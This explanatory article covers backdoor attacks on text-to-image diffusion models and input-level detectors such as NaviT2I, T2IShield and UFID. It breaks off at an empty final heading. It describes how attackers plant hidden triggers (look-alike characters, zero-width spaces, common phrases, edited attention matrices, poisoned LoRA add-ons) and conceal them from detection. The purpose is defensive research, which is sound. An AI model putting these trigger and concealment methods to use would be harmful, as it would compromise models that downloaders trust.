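# Detecting backdoor triggers in text-to-image prompts from neuron activations

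## How a prompt becomes an image, and what a backdoor is

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most of the openly available ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until an image remains. Anyone can download a model such as Stable Diffusion, alter it and share the altered copy. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular signal, the trigger. On every other prompt, the altered copy works much like the original.

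One way to defend against this is to check how each prompt affects the network's internal values before the model generates an image. Zhai, Li and colleagues present a detector that does this, NaviT2I, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*. It blanks out the words of a prompt one at a time and measures how much those values change. Understanding how it works and where it fails requires some knowledge of how the model turns a prompt into an image.

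### From prompt to picture

A program called a tokenizer first splits a prompt, such as "A dog is laying next to a couch", into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps common words such as "dog" and "couch" whole but splits the invented word "mignneko" into "mign" and "neko". Stable Diffusion accepts at most 77 tokens per prompt.

A second network, the text encoder, then converts the tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion uses an existing encoder, CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, so the vectors carry some information about what things look like. The vector for "couch" also depends partly on the words before it, so a single odd character at the start of a prompt can change the vectors of all the tokens that follow.

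In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion follows. They trained a separate network to compress an image into a small array, called the latent, and to expand the latent back into an image. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, each side shrinks by a factor of eight, and each remaining position holds four values. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values, 48 times as many as the 16,384 in its latent. Generation starts with a latent full of random numbers rather than with pixels.

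The denoiser is a network that takes in the noisy latent, the token vectors and the current noise level, and predicts the noise in the latent. Its developers trained it on images to which they had added known noise. Training minimised the squared difference between the true noise $\epsilon$ and the prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, where $z_t$ is the latent at noise level $t$ and $c$ is the encoded prompt. To generate an image, the software repeatedly removes some of the predicted noise and feeds the cleaner latent back into the denoiser. Each pass is a denoising step. The noise level $t$ runs down from 1,000 to 0, but the usual procedures skip most levels and use about 50 steps. Step numbers rise as $t$ falls, so step 1 has the highest $t$ and the most noise.

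The prompt enters at every step, through layers called cross-attention. At each position of the latent, such a layer computes a query from the image so far. From each token's vector it computes a key and a value. The output is

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^{\top}$ measures how well each position matches each token. The softmax turns the matches at a position into weights that add up to one, and the position then receives the tokens' values mixed in those proportions. Where the dog is taking shape, the token "dog" should get a large weight. *A-STAR* (2023) has a picture of this for a cat and a bird: the weights for each word are concentrated on the part of the image where that animal appears.

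After the last step, the decoder expands the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

### Activations, and two kinds of denoiser

A denoiser is a stack of layers. Each layer takes an array of numbers, combines them using learned weights and passes on a new array. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The weights are fixed, but the activations vary with the prompt and the starting noise. Zhai and colleagues use the same starting noise when they compare two prompts, so any difference in the activations at the first step comes from the text.

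Older and newer models arrange these layers differently. Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and XL use a UNet as the denoiser, according to *Redirecting the Flow* (2026). A UNet treats the latent as a grid. Its convolutional layers combine neighbouring positions at several grid sizes, and separate cross-attention layers bring in the text.

Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the UNet with a diffusion transformer, or DiT. The model cuts the latent into patches of 2 × 2 positions, turns each patch into a token, and joins the image and text tokens into one sequence (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). Attention runs over the whole sequence, so information also flows from the image back to the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, describe FLUX, another transformer model, whose sequence for a 512 × 512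 image holds 512 text tokens and 1,024 image tokens. They point out that the block of the attention table from image tokens to text tokens does the job of cross-attention in a UNet, but they argue that many safety techniques built around a separate cross-attention layer do not carry over to these transformers.

Much of the backdoor research still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a UNet model from 2022, largely because earlier attack and defence papers did.

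### Backdoor, trigger and target

Adding a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, to the front of the dog prompt makes no visible difference. This character was the trigger in one of the backdoored models that Zhai and colleagues tested. The target, meaning what the attacker wants drawn, was a patch covering part of the picture. The backdoor worked on 97.8% of triggered prompts (those containing the trigger) and never activated on clean prompts (those without it).

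Both parts of that result matter to an attacker, because a backdoor that often fails is of little use and one that activates at random will be noticed.

A trigger can be a word or character, a sentence structure, or a meaning that many different wordings can express. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes the first two kinds and introduces the third. Targets also vary. Some attacks replace the whole image, and others change only a patch, an object or the style and leave the rest as the prompt describes it.

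A backdoor is different from a jailbreak, in which a user tries to get forbidden output from a sound model. Zhang and colleagues study the jailbreak case, and their adversary can send prompts and look at the results but cannot touch the model's parameters. Such a user might combine several innocent-looking words that together add up to a forbidden scene. With a backdoor, the attacker has already changed the model before anyone types a prompt, and the person typing may be an unwitting victim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the stage at which they happen. In slides for the institute, Vassilev puts backdoor poisoning among the training-time attacks and notes that open models make it easier. ("Training-time" is slightly loose here, since at least one attack on image models edits the weights directly, with no training at all.)

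This difference matters in practice because a filter that looks for forbidden content will find none in "beautiful cat", the trigger in that weight-editing attack.

Ordinary model errors are also different from backdoors, because nobody plans them and no secret signal switches them on. For example, the developers of Stable Diffusion warn that it does badly with prompts like "a red cube on top of a blue sphere".

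A small change in a prompt can transform the picture even when the model has no backdoor. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), an interactive guide to Stable Diffusion, compares two prompts for a cute bunny, one of which also contains a phrase with the word "pixar". The phrase makes the bunny more cartoonish but doesn't change its pose. This is a normal model following its prompt, yet the effect looks rather like that of a backdoor with a style as its target. A detector therefore has to find a change that is too large or too strange for the word that caused it, which is much harder to define than a large change alone.

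### Who is attacking, and what the defender knows

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker and the defender. Here, an attacker plants a backdoor in a text-to-image model and releases it as a clean one, for instance on a public hub such as Hugging Face, as in *PEPPER* (2025). Someone else then downloads the model and uses it. Even a very old model can get many downloads. The Hugging Face page for the first checkpoint of Stable Diffusion v1 shows 69,003 in a single month.

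The person who downloaded the model is the defender. Zhai and colleagues assume that this person

- can see the model's weights and internal values ("white-box access"),
- knows nothing about the backdoor, including the trigger and the target,
- has a limited number of clean prompts, and
- has little computing power to spare.

These assumptions are still standard. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same ones, except for the limit on computing power, and test on both UNet and transformer models.

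The second assumption shapes the detectors most. A defender with a few hundred triggered prompts could train an ordinary classifier to recognise them, but without any, the defender can only learn what clean prompts look like inside the model and flag whatever differs. Clean prompts are easy to get from public collections of image captions, though a "limited" set can be larger than one might expect. The detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 clean prompts by default.

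White-box access is the assumption that most limits who can use the method. Someone who runs a downloaded model has this access, but a customer who sends prompts to a company's website gets back only pictures.

### Three places to put a defence

A defence can act during training, on the finished model, or on the input.

Training-level defences try to stop the model from learning the backdoor, for example by filtering the training data. They require access to the training data and process, which someone who downloads a finished model does not have.

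Model-level defences try to repair the finished model. Typically the defender searches for likely triggers, then prunes or retrains the parts of the network that respond to them. A successful repair would be the most satisfying outcome because it would remove the backdoor. But the number of possible triggers in ordinary text is enormous, the backdoor can be in any of several components of a text-to-image model, and the repair can make the model's normal images worse.

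An input-level defence leaves the model unchanged and handles each prompt as it arrives. It can block prompts that look triggered, as NaviT2I does, or change every prompt to try to break the trigger. *PEPPER* does the latter by rewriting the prompt into a longer description that should produce a similar picture. Zhai and colleagues compare input-level defence to a firewall, and it has similar drawbacks: the backdoor is still there, every benign prompt has to be checked too, and one missed trigger lets the attacker get the target.

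### How to tell whether a detector works

Suppose someone tests a detector on ten prompts, five triggered and five clean. The detector scores each prompt, giving higher scores to more suspicious ones. The model then generates an image from every prompt so the tester can see which images contain the target. The numbers below are invented, and the prompts are listed in order of score.

| Score | Prompt | Target in the image? |
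|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | clean | no |
| 1.2 | clean | yes |
| 1.3 | triggered | no |
| 1.4 | clean | no |
| 1.5 | clean | no |
| 1.9 | triggered | yes |
| 2.3 | clean | no |
| 2.6 | triggered | yes |
| 3.0 | triggered | yes |
| 3.4 | triggered | yes |

The last column describes the backdoor's behavior, not the detector's. Four of the five triggered prompts produce the target, so the attack success rate is 80%. One of the five clean prompts also produces it by accident, so the false triggering rate is 20%. Zhai and colleagues abbreviate this rate as "FAR", which readers could easily mistake for the false alarm rate, a different measure.

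The false alarm rate is the share of clean prompts that the detector flags, and it depends on where the defender sets the threshold. With a threshold of 1.7, the detector flags the five prompts with the highest scores. Four are triggered and one, with a score of 2.3, is clean, so the false alarm rate is 20%. Accuracy, the share of all prompts that the detector classifies correctly, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Raising the threshold to 2.5 removes the false alarm but increases the number of missed triggered prompts from one to two. Accuracy is still 80%, so a defender can't distinguish the two settings by accuracy alone.

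AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Five triggered and five clean prompts make 25 pairs. The triggered prompt at 1.3 scores higher than two clean prompts, the one at 1.9 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The triggered prompt therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%.

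Random scores would give an AUROC of 50%. Chance accuracy is also 50%, but only when half the test prompts contain a trigger, as in the usual test sets.

An AUROC can also fall well below 50%, which means that the ranking is mostly reversed. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li and colleagues measured 5.5% for one existing detector against an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger. The detector almost always ranked triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its ranking would in principle give 94.5%, but a defender who has never seen a triggered prompt can't know to do so. The detector's accuracy in that test was 49.2%, about the same as random guessing.

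## How a hidden trigger changes the image

Attacks on text-to-image models differ in which part of the model holds the backdoor, what triggers it and how it changes the image. An attacker can combine these fairly freely, for instance by using an invisible character to add a small patch, or a common word to produce an entirely different picture. The location matters most for understanding a detector, because it determines where the trigger first affects the computation.

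### Backdoors in the text encoder

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In their opening example, a prompt about boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley because one letter in it is a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter but has a different character code.

Suppose someone enters "a boat on a lake" with the Cyrillic letter in "boat". The tokenizer works with character codes, so it no longer finds the word "boat" and produces other tokens, which the encoder converts into vectors. Even with a clean encoder, a single non-Latin character can bias the picture, as the same group had already found. But the altered encoder returns roughly the vectors that the original encoder would return for "A photo of Rick Astley dancing".

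The backdoor takes full effect before the first denoising step begins. The denoiser computes keys and values from the vectors it receives and generates an image of Astley, just as it would if the user had asked for him. Its weights are unchanged from those its developers published, so inspecting them would not reveal the backdoor.

A trigger affects only its own vector and the ones after it. The encoder pads short prompts to the full 77 positions, so a trigger early in a short prompt still affects nearly all of the vectors, while one near the end of a long prompt affects far fewer. This may be why Struppek and colleagues sometimes saw traces of the original request in the picture, particularly when the trigger was in extra keywords. For some prompts, they had to swap several letters to remove these traces.

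A milder version of the attack changes one attribute of the image and keeps the subject. The encoder encodes the word containing the trigger as if it were, for example, "black and white photo", and the rest of the prompt keeps its meaning.

Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes, and an encoder with 32 of them still produced the targets reliably. The backdoors also worked in image search. When Struppek and colleagues put the encoder with 32 backdoors into a search tool and entered the same query 32 times with a different trigger character each time, it returned pictures close to each target. A model's owner can also use the technique for protection, by tying words associated with nudity to an empty string so that the encoder ignores them, but a prompt about taking a shower may still produce a nude image.

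### Backdoors in the denoiser

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, instead kept the original text encoder and retrained the denoiser to link a trigger to a target. Their attack, BadT2I, usually uses a zero-width space at the front of the prompt as the trigger. Shengfang Zhai, the paper's first author, later led the work on NaviT2I.

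For example, the prompt might be "A dog runs across the field" with that character in front, and the target might be a patch in the upper left corner. The text encoder treats the invisible character as one more token and gives it a vector. The original denoiser would still draw a dog in a field. In the retrained copy, the computation first differs in the cross-attention layers, when they compute a key and a value for the trigger. Positions in the corner give the trigger a large weight and take in its value, so the denoiser's predictions there begin to favour the patch. Positions elsewhere still follow "dog" and "field". Over the following steps, the patch takes shape while the rest of the picture develops as the prompt describes.

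The evidence for this account comes from maps of the attention weights that Zhai and colleagues drew for three backdoored models, using this one prompt. When the target was a patch, the trigger's weight fell on the region of the patch. In a model that turned dogs into cats, it fell on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. When the target was a style, it spread over the whole picture. Zhai and colleagues take this as confirmation that the trigger guides the image. The maps show where the trigger's weight goes but not how much of the change it causes, and retraining can alter any layer of the denoiser. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if cross-attention produces much of the change.

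The dog-to-cat model also drew a kitten when given the trigger and the word "puppy", which the attackers had not used in training. The backdoor therefore applied to the meaning of "dog" and not just to the word.

On clean prompts, the model with the patch backdoor was practically as good as the original. Zhai and colleagues measured its FID, the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones (lower is better), as 13.00, compared with 12.97 for the original. The patch still appeared after 10,000 steps of ordinary additional training. Training on captions with the trigger at the front removed the patch quickly, but a defender would have to know the trigger to do that.

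Other attackers have made smaller changes to the denoiser. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) put the backdoor into low-rank adaptation (LoRA) weights, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without replacing it. People share such add-ons to give a model a new style or character. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, Li and colleagues describe MasqLoRA, a 2026 attack in which the add-on itself carries the backdoor. Someone with a genuine copy of Stable Diffusion could therefore end up with a backdoored model by adding one file.

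In EvilEdit, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, the attacker directly edits the matrices that compute keys and values in the cross-attention layers, without any training. After the edit, the vectors for "beautiful cat" produce much the same keys and values as those for "zebra". The rest of the model is unchanged and generates the image from these altered keys and values. In the paper's title, Wang and colleagues claim to backdoor a model "in one second".

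A backdoor in either the encoder or the denoiser affects the image through the denoiser. A backdoored encoder gives the denoiser different vectors, while a backdoored denoiser computes something different from the vectors it receives. A detector can therefore read the denoiser's activations without knowing which part the attacker altered. Struppek and colleagues expected activation-based detection to be a promising defence, though they didn't build such a detector.

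### A personal concept with the wrong pictures

Personalisation methods teach a model about something it has never seen, such as a user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. The user picks a name, often a made-up word plus a category ("[V] dog"), and the method ties it to the photographs. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues showed in *Personalization as a Shortcut* (2023) that this creates a backdoor if the photographs don't match the name. In their main example, the name is "beautiful car" and the photographs show a chow chow, a breed of dog.

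One study compared two personalisation methods, Textual Inversion and DreamBooth. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the tokenizer's dictionary and learns a vector for it, without changing the denoiser. The whole phrase "beautiful car" can be one such entry, so "beautiful" and "car" keep their usual meanings outside that phrase. DreamBooth keeps the existing dictionary and retrains the denoiser to respond differently to tokens already in it.

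Textual Inversion produced a much better backdoor than DreamBooth. Huang and colleagues tested it with ten combinations of trigger and target, and in each, at least 99% of the images from triggered prompts showed the target. With DreamBooth, the share ranged from 44% to 100%, and images from clean prompts were so badly damaged that most users would soon notice something was wrong. When the prompt asked for a photo of a fridge, a CLIP-based classifier recognised a fridge in an average of 6% of the DreamBooth-poisoned models' images, compared with 94% of the clean model's.

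Huang and colleagues also report an average success rate of 99.3% for the Textual Inversion version, compared with 69.4% for BadT2I. This comparison is less impressive than it looks because they tested their version on one short template, "A photo of a", followed by the trigger. The 69.4% matches the average of BadT2I's two object backdoors, which Zhai and colleagues tested on varied captions from a public collection.

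They are probably also too pessimistic in expecting a defender to struggle to find the extra dictionary entry among tens of thousands of others. If the model uses the standard CLIP dictionary, the defender could compare it with the public original.

### Choosing a trigger

The person typing the prompt usually isn't the attacker, so the attacker needs another way to insert the trigger. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a tool that "improves" people's prompts, or spread ready-made prompts online for others to copy. Look-alike and invisible characters suit this approach because the victim can't see them. Struppek and colleagues list 17 possible substitutes for the letter "o" alone, although several have visible accents. However, a simple program can find these triggers by checking for unusual characters.

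That check would miss a trigger made of ordinary letters. A rare or invented word such as "mignneko" is visible, but hardly anyone will type it by accident. If the trigger is a common word such as "kitty", victims will type it themselves, so the attacker doesn't need a malicious tool to insert it but can't control when the backdoor activates.

Using a common word as the trigger can also activate the backdoor on prompts that don't contain it. Chou and colleagues tested ten triggers and measured how similar the encoder's output was for captions with and without each one. They had left the encoder unchanged, so the denoiser could distinguish triggered captions only by this difference in output. When the two outputs were very similar, clean and triggered captions produced the target about equally often. "Mignneko" changed the output a lot and worked well on both caption collections. "Anonymous"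 worked well on descriptions of faces but badly on Pokémon captions, where adding it barely changed the encoder's output.

Zhai and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried "I love diffusion" as the trigger for BadT2I. At first, some prompts containing only part of the phrase also produced the patch. They fixed this by training the model further on such prompts, and the backdoor then activated only when the full phrase came at the beginning of the prompt.

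An attacker can also build a trigger from two ordinary words, so that the backdoor activates only when a prompt contains both "beautiful" and "cat", for example. The trigger can also be a whole sentence, such as "I like this photo." This looks like a harmless remark at the beginning or end of a prompt, and it spreads the trigger over several ordinary tokens.

An implicit trigger has no fixed wording. In the IBA attack, the trigger is the structure of the sentence. Li and colleagues, in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, describe IBA prompts as natural and grammatically plausible and say the attack also reduces the traces a trigger leaves inside the model, both of which make detection harder.

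### Choosing a target, and obeying the rest of the prompt

The boundaries between whole-image, patch, object and style targets are slightly unclear. VillanDiffusion's target is one particular image, which the model reproduces each time. The version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt uses a description as its target, so the model draws a new picture of Astley, or of a leaping whale, each time. NaviT2I (Zhai and colleagues) classifies both as whole-image targets, while *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this version of Rickrolling as object replacement.

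Replacing the whole image is the most dramatic change a trigger can make and the easiest to notice. A user who asks for a boat and gets a pop singer will suspect the model or at least complain. If the picture shows the right scene with one thing changed, the user may mistake the change for an ordinary error, because image models make many of them.

Some attacks make sense only if the model follows the rest of the prompt. Struppek and colleagues linked the word "male" to extra attributes, so that prompts about men produced men with those attributes. They warn that an attacker could use such backdoors to reinforce racial or gender stereotypes without users realising it. A slanted picture of a man works as propaganda only if it still looks like what the user wanted. Huang and colleagues add that an image of a specific politician can do more harm than an image of an unspecified person.

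A backdoor that changes only part of the image is also harder to detect automatically. In *BlackMirror*, Li and colleagues tested a simple check that uses CLIP to measure how well each picture matches its prompt. A low score would suggest that the model had drawn something else. Triggered and clean prompts had clearly different scores for VillanDiffusion, but their scores overlapped heavily for BadT2I and EvilEdit because most of the picture still matched the prompt. Comparing several pictures with each other has the same weakness, because pictures with only one manipulated element can vary as much as normal ones.

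Subtler backdoors succeed less often. In the original tests of BadT2I, the best patch backdoor succeeded on 98.8% of triggered prompts, compared with 75.7% for the best style backdoor and 73% for the best object backdoor. Zhai and colleagues also found that the model learned the patch considerably faster. Adding the same pixels in the same corner is presumably easier than replacing the dog in any scene with a convincing cat.

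### The eight attacks used to test NaviT2I

Zhai and colleagues tested NaviT2I on eight backdoors covering five of these methods. They used some publicly released models and built the others with the attackers' published code or, for personalisation, a public Textual Inversion program.

| Attack | Part that holds the backdoor | Trigger | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Text encoder | Oriya digit zero, which resembles "o" | Whole image: a whale leaping out of the water |
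| Rickrolling, attribute | Text encoder | Oriya letter that resembles "O" | Style: a Rembrandt painting |
| BadT2I, one token | Denoiser | Zero-width space | Patch |
| BadT2I, sentence | Denoiser | "I like this photo." | Patch |
| VillanDiffusion, one token | Add-on weights | "kitty" | Whole image: a hacker |
| VillanDiffusion, several tokens | Add-on weights | "mignneko" | Whole image: a hacker |
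| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices | "beautiful cat" | Object: cat becomes zebra |
| Personalisation | Learned token | "* car" | Object: car becomes chow chow |

The last row contains a correction. Zhai and colleagues give the target as "cat" to "chow chow", but their trigger names a car, and the original example from Huang and colleagues uses "beautiful car" and pictures of a chow chow, so "cat" is almost certainly a misprint for "car". In one sentence, Huang and colleagues mistakenly describe a "beautiful dog" trigger that produces a car, but their figures consistently show the reverse. The asterisk stands for the newly learned part of the name.

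The eight backdoors vary in where they sit in the model and in how they change the image. Only three replace the whole image, so a detector can't do well overall by recognising that effect alone. The triggers vary less. Some are one token long and others several, but all are specific characters or words that a defender could in principle find and blank out. None is implicit, so results on these eight can't show how well a detector works on a trigger based on grammar or meaning.

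### What has followed

All eight attacks use methods published between 2022 and 2024, and attackers have since developed newer ones. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li and colleagues see a general shift towards attacks that need fewer resources and are better concealed. Personalisation and EvilEdit already needed only a few pictures or none. STEBA (2026) plants a backdoor faster and with less memory. IBA and the semantic-level attack from 2026 mainly improve concealment by not using a fixed trigger word.

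Not every new attack has a subtle trigger, however. In the tests for *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, MasqLoRA's trigger is "cool car", a phrase much like "beautiful cat", and STEBA's is the clumsy "A Object:". These two attacks are new in how they get the backdoor into the model, so a detector that responds to individual tokens might still catch them.

The older attacks are still used as tests. In September 2026, Li and colleagues included Rickrolling, BadT2I and EvilEdit alongside the two newer ones. But papers don't always use the same version of an attack. Li and colleagues used a Cyrillic "o" for Rickrolling, whereas Zhai and colleagues used two Oriya characters. The tokenizer can split these characters differently, which matters for a method that blanks out one token at a time. Two papers can therefore correctly report different detection rates for Rickrolling.

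## The assumption that a trigger decides the whole image

If someone changes "couch" to "bridge" in a prompt about a dog, the picture should change too. If it stays almost the same, something other than the visible words may be controlling it. T2IShield and UFID, the two earlier detectors that Zhai and colleagues compared with NaviT2I, both rest on this idea. The argument behind them goes like this:

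1. A trigger fixes the output, whatever the rest of the input contains.
2. Changing the rest of a triggered input therefore leaves the output nearly the same, while a similar change to a clean input alters it.
3. An unusually stable output therefore reveals a trigger.

Zhai and colleagues call the assumption that a trigger decides the whole image "trigger dominance". The argument also depends on clean inputs reacting to small changes, because stability is a sign of a trigger only if clean inputs rarely show it.

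### Its origin in image classifiers

Researchers first used this argument to protect image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it on a network that reads handwritten digits. They planted a backdoor that made the network read any digit as a 7 if the picture had a small square in the bottom right corner. Then they blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits. The network's answers changed from blend to blend when the square was absent, but were always 7 when it was present.

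To score an incoming picture, STRIP blends it with $N$ others (100 in most of the tests) and averages the entropy of the network's answers:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. A low $H$ means that the network is confident about nearly every blend, and STRIP takes this as the sign of a trigger. (Strictly, the formula measures confidence about each blend and not agreement between blends. A network that confidently gave a different answer each time would also score low.) The defender needs only clean pictures to set the threshold. With thresholds chosen to reject 1% of clean pictures, STRIP caught every triggered one in tests on small photographs and on traffic signs.

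Gao and colleagues suggested that STRIP could also work on text. The defender would replace some words at random, which would usually leave the trigger in place, and check whether the prediction stayed the same. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP beyond images but still relies on the trigger working regardless of the input.

Gao and colleagues also knew of an exception, since an attacker can make a trigger that works only on certain classes. The one they built succeeded on 98.2% of pictures from the seven classes they had chosen, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They concluded that STRIP would probably miss such a backdoor unless the defender already had triggered examples. EvilEdit's trigger works in much the same way, since "beautiful" does nothing unusual unless it appears next to "cat".

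Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, kept the argument and changed the disturbance. They multiplied all the pixel values in a picture by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capped them at the maximum, and counted how many of the five copies kept the original label. On one standard collection of photographs, SCALE-UP reached an average AUROC of 93% over six attacks, compared with 76% for STRIP. STRIP did no better than chance on two of the six. One of these warps the whole picture slightly, and the other makes a different trigger pattern for each picture. Guo and colleagues blame hidden assumptions in the older detectors, such as that the trigger looks the same everywhere. SCALE-UP drops that assumption but still needs the trigger to fix the label. (Li and colleagues later took it as one of their models for *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, which multiplies attention scores instead of pixels.)

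Trigger dominance is a natural assumption for a classifier because the output is a single label, so a trigger that controls the label controls the whole output. But a generated image can contain an attacker's patch in one corner and still show the dog the user asked for in the rest.

### T2IShield: attention maps that look alike

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for trigger dominance inside the denoiser, so it doesn't need to change any words in the prompt. A token's attention map is its cross-attention weights laid out over the positions of the latent. In a clean prompt, "dog" and "couch" have clearly different maps. The paper found that in triggered prompts, the maps of the other words come to resemble the trigger's, and it named this the "Assimilation Phenomenon". It explains the effect by proposing that a trigger has to suppress the other tokens to produce its own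 content.

The detector records the maps at all 50 denoising steps and averages them over the steps, which gives one map $M^{(i)}$ for each of the $L$ tokens. T2IShield then has two ways of measuring how alike the maps are. The simpler one uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar{M}\right\rVert_F,$$

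where $\bar{M}$ is the average of all the maps. $F$ is therefore the average distance between a token's map and the average map.

In an invented case with two tokens and four positions, suppose "dog" has weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. "Couch" then has weights of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, because the weights at each position add up to one. The average is 0.5 at every position, each map differs from it by 0.4, and $F$ is 0.8. If a trigger reduces that difference to 0.05 at each position, $F$ falls to 0.1. Real maps have many more positions, and T2IShield flags a prompt when $F$ is below 2.5.

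A single distance loses most of the information in the maps, so the second test uses their covariance, which describes how the maps vary together:

1. Turn each map into a list of numbers and compress the list to 20 values with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
2. Compute the 20 × 20 covariance matrix of these values across the tokens. Its size is the same for short and long prompts.
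3. Take the matrix logarithm. Covariance matrices form a curved space, where simple classifiers work badly, and the logarithm maps them to an ordinary flat one.
4. Project the result onto a line that separates clean prompts from triggered ones as well as possible.

Finding the line between clean and triggered prompts requires examples of both. Wang and colleagues trained the covariance test on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, and also used triggered prompts to choose the threshold of 2.5. A defender who knows nothing about the backdoor has no triggered prompts to use. The test prompts used different triggers and targets from the training prompts, but they came from the same two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. When trained on VillanDiffusion alone, the covariance test caught only 67.6% of triggered prompts from Rickrolling, compared with 85.8% after training on both.

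Wang and colleagues report their main results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are triggered) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags). The Frobenius test scored 95.0% on Rickrolling and 78.0% on VillanDiffusion, while the covariance test scored 90.8% and 86.9%. The Frobenius test scored lower on VillanDiffusion because its precision there was only 66.1%. If each trigger's test set had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, it must have flagged about half of the clean ones, which would make it useless as a filter on its own. They explain that Rickrolling makes the maps alike in both shape and strength, whereas under VillanDiffusion the maps still differ in strength, as they do in clean prompts.

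T2IShield also tries to find the trigger within a flagged prompt, and this step depends even more directly on the trigger deciding the whole image. It splits the prompt in half and checks whether an image generated from either half closely resembles the original. It repeats this on the half that passes until one token is left. If neither half passes, it dismisses the prompt as a false alarm. This worked well on the same two attacks, with an F1 score of 86.4%. But if the target is a patch, half the prompt would produce a different scene with the same patch. The two images would look rather different, so T2IShield could dismiss a real trigger.

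### UFID: pictures that look alike

In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) test for stability using only prompts and finished images, so even a customer of a closed image service could use their detector. They reason that a backdoor adds a second route from the input to the image. Disturbing a clean prompt changes the image because the whole prompt determines it, but when a prompt contains a trigger, the trigger mostly determines the image and its effect survives the disturbance.

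For models that start from random noise and take no prompt, UFID adds a little more noise. It can't do that to words, so it appends random phrases instead. A prompt about a boat on a lake might become one about a boat on a lake and "Iron Man", and another might end in "Kitchen Dish Washer". The model makes a picture from each version. An image encoder, by default CLIP, turns the pictures into vectors, and UFID computes the cosine similarity $s_{mn}$ between every pair. It treats the pictures as points in a graph joined by these similarities and calculates the graph density,

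$$D = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{m<n}s_{mn},$$

where $K$ is the number of pictures. Four pictures make six pairs, but the formula divides by 12, so $D$ is half the average similarity. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, the density is 0.45. If every pair has a similarity of 0.6, it is 0.30. UFID flags a prompt whose density is above a threshold, which it sets from the pictures for about 20 clean prompts. (Zhai and colleagues count four pictures per prompt. Guan and colleagues' pseudocode also generates one from the unchanged prompt, which makes five.)

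Guan and colleagues support the method with a proof, but it assumes most of what it needs to show. One of its conditions is that clean pictures are already more varied than backdoored ones by a certain margin, and its conclusion is that a gap remains after the disturbance. The proof is also about added noise rather than added words.

In the UFID paper's own tests on captions of faces, the method's AUROC was 96% for VillanDiffusion, 90% for the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, 87% for the version that changes an attribute, and 82% for personalisation. The scores tended to be higher when the trigger controlled more of the picture.

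Guan and colleagues write that UFID will be limited when the backdoored pictures are as varied as clean ones, and give BadT2I as their example. If its trigger turns motorbikes into bicycles, the bicycles can appear in as many different scenes as the motorbikes would have. The density scores for clean and triggered prompts then overlap almost completely.

Their remedy is a second score, which uses CLIP to measure how badly the picture matches the prompt. With it, the AUROC was 90% for BadT2I's patch backdoor, 94% for the object backdoor and 86% for the style backdoor, on 100 ChatGPT-written prompts of each kind. These are good results, but the improvement has little to do with stability. It also may not carry over to other prompts, because CLIP match scores for BadT2I overlapped heavily in *BlackMirror*.

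### Where the assumption fails

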